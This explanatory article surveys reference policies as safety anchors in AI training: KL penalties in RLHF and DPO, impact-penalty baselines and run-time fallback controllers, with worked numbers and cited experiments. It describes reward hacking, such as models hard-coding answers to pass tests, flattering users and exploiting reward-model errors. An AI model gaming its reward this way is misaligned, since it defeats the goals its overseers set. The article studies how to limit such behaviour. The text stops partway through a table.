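# Reference policies as safety anchors: KL penalties, impact-measure baselines and fallback controllers

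## What a reference policy is and three ways to use one

A reference policy is a way of behaving that engineers assume is acceptable and use as a fixed point for a system whose own behaviour they cannot vouch for. They may compare the system with the reference policy, keep the system close to it, or let the reference policy take control. The idea is used mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that scored well. This training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

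Different fields have different names for a reference policy. People who train language models call it a reference model or base policy, people who study side effects call it a baseline, and control engineers call it a backup controller. "Anchor" is a looser word for the same thing.

### Why the reward is not enough

The reward in training is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but they might well reward average speed, because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. Average speed is then the proxy reward, which training maximises, and the true reward is a short commute. With enough optimisation, the autonomous cars learn to block the highway on-ramps. Highway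 traffic then flows freely and average speed rises, while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't serve the intended goal or that harm it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists other cases, including a racing-game agent that spins in circles to collect points and language models that hard-code answers to pass a program's tests. Milder versions in chatbots include padding answers and flattering users.

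The proxy usually works at first, which is part of the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as "unhackable" if a higher expected proxy reward never brings a lower expected true reward. If every possible policy counts, including those that choose at random between actions, the only proxies that qualify are a constant reward, which gives the system nothing to learn, and, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, a rescaled copy of the true reward, which nobody has. But this condition covers even absurd policies,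 and a proxy only has to be good over the behaviour that the system will actually produce. Instead of looking for a better reward, designers can therefore restrict that behaviour.

### What the reference adds

A reference policy contains information that the reward lacks. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a training penalty on behaviour that is very rare among human drivers also applies to blocking the ramp, even though no designer thought to forbid it.

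Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, so training on the negative of the true reward isn't hacking, even though the results are terrible. The second condition sets a practical threshold, because a designer whose optimised policy falls below it would have done better to deploy the reference. But the threshold is relative, so a policy can earn more true reward than a bad reference and still be bad.

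According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a language model's reference policy encodes fluency, instruction-following and information about which responses are reasonable; without a penalty for departing from it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that holding a policy near a reference also suppresses valuable improvement and leaves open what the objective should have been. They would rather change the objective to allow for errors in the reward. Their objection seems fair, because a reference limits how far a flawed reward can move a policy but doesn't correct the reward.

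### Use one: a KL penalty during training

The reference policy is usually the base model, a copy of the language model that engineers freeze before reinforcement learning starts. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the typical choice as a snapshot taken between supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve as the reference.

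Training then compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text, usually with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the sum, over all outcomes, of the learned policy's probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the reference policy's. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the model can either correct it or agree with it. The base model agrees 1% of the time. After some training, the learned policy agrees 50% of the time. The divergence is

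0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats.

If the base model had instead agreed half the time and the learned policy had moved to 99%, the shift would again be 49 percentage points, but the divergence would be only 0.64 nats. The divergence grows most when the learned policy moves towards something the reference nearly rules out, and it becomes infinite if the policy ever uses an action to which the reference gives zero probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason the measure suits safety work.

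A KL penalty can also be lenient. If the learned policy raises an action's probability ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, this adds about 0.08 nats to the divergence. The increase is small because the divergence is an average over what the learned policy does, and the policy still seldom takes that action. Whether a rare bad action stays rare therefore depends on how much divergence the training run tolerates.

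The training objective is the proxy reward minus a penalty, which is the divergence times a coefficient, beta. With beta at 0.5, the penalty for the first shift above is about 0.81 units of reward, so training favors the new habit only if it raises the proxy reward by more than that. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the divergence for a whole policy as an average over the states that the learned policy reaches. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives the penalty two purposes, preserving what the model already knew and mitigating reward hacking. A setting that works well for the first purpose may not work well for the second.

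### Use two: an impact penalty against a counterfactual

An impact penalty compares states of the world instead of probabilities. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that designers use one because they can describe the task fairly well but cannot list everything that should stay as it was. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for that list. It relies on the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves.

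Impact measures often compare the actual state of the world with a counterfactual baseline, which is the state it would be in if the agent had followed some default behaviour, usually doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines doing nothing as a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a weight times the deviation of the actual state from the baseline state.

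Their two household examples show why the penalty has a weight. A robot crossing a room can take the shortest path and break a vase, or go around it and lose a little time. Another robot has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the weight makes the penalty larger than the value of a few saved seconds and smaller than the value of an omelette. A flat rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however valuable it was.

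The reference policy here is "do nothing", which is easy to overlook because nobody trained it. Designers still have to decide whether to run the comparison from the agent's first step, run it from only the last step, or use the starting state instead. The default does not have to be inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first measures harm against one fixed reference action, then lets a reference policy supply a different action at each step.

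### Use three: a fallback controller at run time

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the episode to introduce a general design.

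An advanced controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system in normal operation. In the F-16 this was a human pilot, but it could also be a neural network. A decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed action, and switches to a simpler fallback controller when safety requires it. Here the reference policy is the fallback controller, which replaces the advanced controller's action rather than shaping what it learns.

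Timing matters as much as the quality of the fallback. The decision module has to switch before the system leaves the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour is already outside that set, even though it has not hit anything yet, because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

The design's guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller does, so engineers can change that controller without repeating the safety proof. The guarantee depends instead on the other parts of the system. In one approach that Hobbs and colleagues describe, engineers verify the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. In another, the fallback only proposes an escape route, a simulation checks it, and the system keeps the last route that passed. Both approaches depend on a model of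 the physical system, and a large enough error in the model invalidates the guarantee.

| Method | What the reference is | What the method compares | When | What happens on departure | What must be true of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Usually the base model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning | Probabilities of actions under the learned policy and the reference | During training | The training reward falls by beta times the divergence | It gives harmful actions very low probability in the situations the learned policy will reach |
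| Impact penalty | A default behaviour, usually doing nothing | The actual state of the world and the counterfactual state | At each step for which the agent receives reward | The reward falls in proportion to the deviation | Following it would leave the world in an acceptable state, and the estimate of that state is accurate |
| Fallback controller | A simpler controller with a known way to keep the system safe | The current or predicted state and the recoverable set | While the system runs | The fallback's action replaces the advanced controller's | It can keep the system safe from every state in which it takes over |

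A large enough proxy reward can outweigh either penalty, so the agent may still depart from the base model or break a vase. The fallback controller can block an action regardless of its reward, at least when the decision module works. None of the conditions in the last column concerns skill at the task, so a policy that is mediocre at the task can still serve as the reference.

### Reference policy and trusted policy

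Those conditions are hard to meet because the reference policy is often not the policy that people trust. A trusted policy is behaviour that people have confidence in, such as that of careful human demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues use "trusted" to mean only that the policy avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. The reference policy, however, is whatever the engineers could write down, train or run. For example, a base model trained to predict human text only approximates people, and it can make mistakes that they would not.

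A two-outcome example shows that a policy can match an imitator perfectly without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose careful demonstrators never take a certain action, and a model trained on limited data to imitate them gives that action a probability of 1%. This is excellent imitation, since the divergence from the demonstrators to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A learned policy that matches the imitator exactly has a KL penalty of zero. But it takes the action one time in a hundred, so the divergence from the policy to the demonstrators is infinite.

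The other two methods have the same gap in a less mathematical form. Impact measures use "do nothing" as a proxy for leaving a place as its occupants would want it, and the F-16's fallback controller uses a roll and pull-up as a proxy for a competent pilot's recovery.

### Three questions to ask of any reference

*Is it safe?* Each method assumes that its reference behaves acceptably in the situations where the method relies on it. Doing nothing is fine for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues observe that for a car on a highway it probably means a crash. An impact penalty would then use the crash as its harmless baseline. A fallback can also be unsafe because its inputs are wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a faulty navigation sensor must not cause the F-16's system to roll the aircraft inverted and pull it down into the ground. When the reference imitates a trusted policy, engineers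 have to check the imitation separately from the people it imitates.

Using a reference policy assumes that whatever justified it when engineers approved it still holds. A base model stays frozen while the learned policy moves into situations that the base model's makers never examined. Some training runs address this with reference resets, which replace the reference with a more recent copy of the learned policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses these resets. The new reference is up to date, but it is not the model that engineers approved. A fallback controller can similarly become outdated if the vehicle or terrain no longer matches its model.

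*Can it be gamed?* The last assumption is that the agent cannot satisfy the comparison while defeating its purpose. This may fail because the agent influences the comparison, even if it has no intent to game it. A baseline that starts from the agent's previous state depends on the agent's earlier actions. When the reference is reset to the learned policy, any bad habit in that policy becomes part of the standard. An advanced controller chooses the states from which the fallback has to recover.

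## Setting up a KL penalty

A KL penalty adds one term to the training objective, but setting it up takes half a dozen decisions, and one natural way of coding it has no penalising effect. It helps to know in advance which policy the training should produce, and for this objective that policy can be derived exactly.

### The objective and its optimum

Let y be a complete response, r(y) its proxy reward, π(y) the probability that the learned policy gives it, and ρ(y) the probability that the reference gives it. Training maximises

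expected r(y) − beta × KL(π ‖ ρ),

where the expectation is over responses sampled from the learned policy. The divergence is an average over the same responses, so the two terms merge into the expected value of

r(y) − beta × ln(π(y) / ρ(y)).

Now multiply every reference probability by exp(r(y)/beta), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

q(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

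Written in terms of q, the objective becomes

beta × ln Z − beta × KL(π ‖ q).

Z doesn't depend on the learned policy π, and the divergence from q is zero only when π equals q, so q is the optimum. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, which extends the result to agents that act over many steps.

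*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the result in a convenient form. At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs equals their ratio under the reference multiplied by exp(reward difference / beta).

### A rare bad response

Suppose the reference gives a bad response a probability of 0.0001, and the proxy reward mistakenly scores it 5 points above the other responses, which all have equal scores. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(5/beta).

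| Beta | Multiplier on the odds | Probability of the bad response | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.002 nats |
| 1 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 nats |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 nats |
| 0.25 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 9.2 nats |

Halving beta squares the multiplier, which is why the response is still uncommon at beta 1 but is the usual answer at beta 0.5. Its probability reaches 50% at a beta of about 0.54. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so a value of beta can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward.

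### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula for q as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The reference is the prior, exp(r(y)/beta) is the evidence, and q is the posterior. In their derivation the reward is never positive, so exp(r(y)) can stand for a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. When beta is 1, q is the reference's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Beta sets the weight of the evidence. The update is modest with a strong penalty, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, while a weak penalty comes close to treating the evidence as certain.

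One argument for a KL penalty holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The penalty keeps the variety of the original model's responses.

The Bayesian reading also shows that a small prior gives little protection, since enough evidence overwhelms any prior above zero. Designers who can specify the bad outputs can do better than a penalty. For a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives every text with a curse zero probability, whatever its reward, and rescales the rest. But this only works for outputs that designers can specify, and they mostly want a reference for the ones they can't. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian reading offers little help in choosing settings such as beta.

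### The same reference inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The reference is easy to miss there because nothing in the code says "penalty". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for q and solve it for the reward:

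r(y) = beta × ln(q(y) / ρ(y)) + beta × ln Z.

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in reward. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the ln Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss that training can compute from the two models' probabilities:

−ln σ( beta × [ ln(π(preferred)/ρ(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)) ] ),

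where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

So DPO has the same optimum and the same sensitivity to beta. A reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the better response about 73% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by 22,026, a large shift for a fairly mild preference. The loss also has no term for responses that appear in none of the pairs, so whether a rare bad response stays rare depends on how the training generalises.

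### Where the penalty came from

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used the method on a network that composed melodies. They trained it to predict the next note, froze a copy as the "prior policy", and then rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. The simplest version of their reward added only each note's log-probability under the frozen copy, and the optimal policy was deterministic. Also subtracting the note's log-probability under the learned policy turned the term into a KL penalty and restored variety.

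In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied a KL penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model was valid and to preserve variety. In their story-continuation tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), kept a penalty at each token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

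### Which model is the reference

InstructGPT used the usual reference, the model after supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the reference should also be the model that produced the response pairs. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch with the original model.

A file of weights doesn't fully specify a policy, though, because the policy also depends on sampling temperature, among other things. Ziegler and colleagues divided the pretrained model's raw scores by a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and used the sharpened model as the reference. In a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.7 cuts a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.000002. In the worked example, the bad response at beta 0.5 would then reach 4% instead of 69%. Code that samples at one temperature and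 scores the reference at another uses a different reference from the one intended.

The prompt format matters too. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025), the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model solved 26% of a set of maths problems with a chat template and 43% without one.

A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed that staying close to a reference model can keep text fluent without keeping it decent. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL term. The resulting model optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. The KL penalty didn't prevent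 this because the reference also gave sexually explicit text some probability.

### Reverse or forward KL

Most authors call the divergence used so far, KL(π ‖ ρ), the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over the reference's responses instead of the learned policy's. (Some papers swap the names, so it is safer to check the formula.) The forward KL mainly penalises a policy for dropping things that the reference does, and it penalises new behaviour only lightly. If a policy puts half its probability on responses that the reference never gives and otherwise copies the reference, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is only 0.69 nats.

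The forward penalty also changes the optimum. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the solution as beta × ρ(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the worked example with a beta of 1, the bad response has a probability of 80%, compared with 1.5% under the reverse KL. Reducing that probability to 1% would take a beta of about 5.

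The reverse KL is clearly the right choice when the reference is meant to keep rare bad behaviour rare. However, a common implementation meant to apply the reverse KL actually applies something close to the forward KL.

### In the reward or in the loss, and with which estimator

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training estimates the divergence from samples. The code generates a response, runs both models over it and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, subtracts one summed log-probability from the other. Practitioners call this estimate K1:

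K1 = ln(π(y) / ρ(y)).

An alternative, K3, adds a quantity that averages zero and usually reduces the noise:

K3 = ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) + ρ(y)/π(y) − 1.

Suppose training has raised the probability of the bad response from 0.01% to 2%. K1 is then 5.30 for the bad response and −0.02 for any other, while K3 is 4.30 and 0.0002 respectively. Both average 0.086 nats, the true divergence.

Training code can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, which GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models) made common. The choice matters because a change in the policy affects the divergence by changing both how often each response is sampled and the log-ratio of each response. A penalty in the reward accounts only for the change in sampling, while a penalty in the loss accounts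 only for the change in log-ratios.

With K1, the second effect averages to zero. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Tang and Munos showed that K3 in the loss has the gradient of the forward KL, and that this gradient comes entirely from the term meant only to reduce noise.

Shah and colleagues tried all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on 7,500 maths problems, with beta at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

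| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, and the more accurate of the two stable set-ups |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at two of the four betas for Qwen and three for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, but less accurate |

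An example suggests why K3 does so badly in the reward. Suppose the learned policy has cut a token's probability to 0.001, while the reference gives it 0.5. If the policy samples that token, it is acting as the reference would, and K1 gives it a bonus of 6.2. K3 gives it a penalty of 493, which drives the policy further from the reference.

Of the two stable set-ups, K1 in the reward did noticeably better. At beta 0.05, the Qwen model with K1 in the reward scored 64.0% on held-out maths problems and 50.8% on college physics, a subject outside its training. With K3 in the loss it scored 61.3% and 42.9%. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths at beta 0.001, however, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward for the same divergence. This may be because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two gradients pointed in nearly the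 same direction. When they started far from the reference, by training an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, K3 in the loss made hardly any progress.

These experiments measured accuracy, reward and divergence, but none tested whether a rare harmful response stayed rare. The forward KL calculation is the better guide to that, and it is a strong argument against using K3 in the loss.

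K1 in the reward is the sensible default. If a penalty has to go in the loss, there are two ways to correct its gradient. Shah and colleagues put the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient with either K1 or K3, and their results matched or beat those from K3 in the loss alone. The other way is to use K2, half the square of the log-ratio. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but Tang and Munos show that differentiating it gives the correct gradient for a single choice. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that training on whole sequences stayed smooth with K2, whereas the ratio inside K3 magnified instabilities.

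All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy. Large training runs often use responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, and then none of the four combinations has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues still found that such runs were stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss at a beta of 0.005, and unstable without a penalty.

### Fixed beta, adaptive beta or a hard budget

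Most recipes use a fixed beta. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, or 0.0325 with its larger reward models. Ziegler and colleagues also scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference's outputs, which makes their values of beta interpretable. At beta 0.1, a response with a reference probability of 0.0001 reaches a probability of 50% if it scores only 0.92 standard deviations above the other responses, assuming they all score alike. In practice the threshold is higher, because other high-scoring responses compete with it. These penalties are still weak compared with the worked example.

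A larger beta can reduce task performance. In Shah and colleagues' runs with K1 in the reward, doubling beta from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the Qwen model's physics score from 50.8% to 41.9%.

The same beta can also produce quite different divergences in runs that differ only in their random seed, so Ziegler and colleagues sometimes let beta vary. Their controller computes the relative error (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies beta by 1 plus a tenth of the result. Beta therefore changes by at most 2% per update and needs about 35 updates to double. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of 24 tokens. According to Lambert, practitioners have since gone back to a small fixed beta, and many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

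An adaptive beta makes runs comparable, but it is an odd safety device because the controller weakens the penalty when the divergence is below the target, until the policy has moved further from the reference. A hard budget sets only an upper limit. The designers stop training or reject an update once the divergence reaches a fixed number of nats.

How much can a policy do within a budget? To make a response with a reference probability of 0.0001 happen half the time, the least divergence it needs is

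0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.0001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9999) ≈ 4.26 − 0.35 ≈ 3.9 nats.

Both of Ziegler and colleagues' targets are above that, and 10 nats is enough to make the response certain. A response's rarity gives limited protection, since one a hundred times rarer needs only 2.3 nats more. Guaranteeing that the response's probability stays below 1% requires a budget of about 0.036 nats for the whole response, which leaves very little room to learn anything.

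If the designers clip the reward to a limited range, a fixed beta guarantees that, at the optimum, the odds of any set of bad responses are at most exp(range/beta) times their odds under the reference policy. With a range of 5 and a beta of 1, the odds can rise by a factor of at most about 148, whatever mistakes the reward model makes inside that range.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the divergence for a given beta before any training. The method samples responses from the base model, scores them, and weights each by exp(r(y)/beta). The weighted average reward divided by beta, minus the log of the average weight, estimates the divergence at the optimum. This can rule out a bad beta with little compute, but it doesn't account for responses missing from the sample. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000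 has a 90% chance of missing the bad response, and the estimate at beta 0.5 would then be zero, when the true figure is 5.7 nats.

They also found that two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved clearly less reward than the theoretical best for the same divergence, so a real run may not reach q. This gives only limited reassurance, because a policy can move far from the reference without gaining much reward.

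*GARDO* varies the KL penalty by sample instead of over time. It penalizes only the roughly 10% of images whose proxy reward looks most suspicious, judged by how much higher the proxy ranks them than two other reward models do. This leaves the rest of training freer, but the safeguard now depends on those two models ranking flawed images lower than the proxy does.

### Per-token or whole-episode accounting

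The KL divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A typical set-up, such as the one in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gives the reward at the last token and subtracts a penalty at every token. Those penalties add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, so splitting the penalty across tokens doesn't change the total.

Treating each token's penalty separately during training causes problems because an early token affects which situations the model meets later, and so how far it will diverge there. Tang and Munos show that a loss built from separate token penalties leaves out this effect, so its gradient is at best part of the correct one. They instead penalize each token using its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. When they trained a small model to match a large one, whole-sequence gradients reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level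 version.

Averaging the divergence over tokens can also hide a problem. Suppose a model agrees to a harmful request in its first token, then continues exactly as the reference would have after that opening. If the divergence at the first token is 3.9 nats, the average over a 1,000-token response is about 0.004 nats per token, which is easy to miss on a training dashboard. Logging each response's total divergence and its largest single-token value would reveal the problem.

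An agent's KL budget has to cover the whole episode, because a limit of 3.9 nats on each of twenty turns allows 78 nats in total. Even a single limit for the episode can let a bad action become more likely than the same limit on one response would, because the agent has more chances to take it. If the reference would take a bad action with probability 0.0001 on each of the twenty turns, it takes that action at least once in about 0.2% of episodes. It takes only 2.4 nats to raise that to half of all episodes.

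## What KL penalties have prevented in experiments

The formula for the optimum shows what a KL penalty permits once training has converged. Showing that the penalty prevents harm in a real run is harder, because it requires a measure of true quality that wasn't used in training.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. Since the gold model could score any response, they could see when the proxy reward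 kept rising but the gold score did not.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before its true quality declined. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy made little difference, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

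None of those runs had a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy score for a given divergence but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. If the result holds, a well-chosen beta prevents the decline in gold score, but so does ending the run at the right moment, and both require knowing where the gold score peaks.

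*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of betas on a 1-billion-parameter model and found that larger ones limited exploration. A method that suppressed updates only where the reward model looked unreliable reached a higher gold score. A KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lowering beta in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still.

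Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related algorithms when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

### How far is too far

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to ruin it, so a limit of 10 nats taken from a best-of-n experiment is a poor guide to a reinforcement learning run.

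The safe distance also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(divergence, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, the labels provide no more information, and moving further from the reference policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

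To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. In practice, 500 times as many comparisons justify only about 6 more nats of KL. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of samples that approximates the ideal optimum, but not reinforcement learning. Their result is a better guide to how a KL budget should grow than to how large it should be.

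### The most reward a penalty allows

For the optimum q, Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace such upper bounds with an exact answer. The derivation starts from the expression for the reward that DPO uses. Average it over responses from q, average it again over responses from the reference ρ, and subtract. The ln Z terms cancel as before, which leaves

gain in expected reward = beta × [KL(q ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ q)].

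The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. The equation holds for any distribution of rewards, and reduces to σ × √(2 × divergence) when the rewards are normally distributed.

In the earlier example of a rare bad response, with beta at 0.5, the two divergences are 5.71 and 1.16 nats, so the gain is 3.44 units of reward, all from the bad response. The equation limits the reward that training maximises, but a policy can reach the limit by exploiting a mistake in that reward.

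Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore also compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. The loss depends on exp(error/beta), where the error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, so a weaker penalty magnifies the reward model's mistakes exponentially. They prove that averaging n reward models makes the remaining loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n, provided the models' errors average out to zero. That condition matters because if every model overrates long answers, their average will too.

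Best-of-n stayed close to the theoretical limit in experiments on safety and summarisation, so it is a useful check on a reinforcement learning run. If best-of-n achieves the same reward at a much smaller divergence, the run has moved the policy much further from the reference than that reward required.

### Why the tail of the reward error matters

All of this assumes that extreme rewards are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows what happens when they aren't. It models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. As the error gets larger, its probability falls at least exponentially fast if the distribution is light-tailed, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

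With heavy-tailed error, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no extra quality. The construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t and find the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds it.
2. Raise their total probability to c/t, where c is the increase in average reward that the policy is after. Leave the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged.
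3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the outputs now scores above t.
4. The KL cost is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. With a heavy tail this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.
5. The policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time. If true quality is itself light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than the reference's.

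Suppose c is 10, and the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

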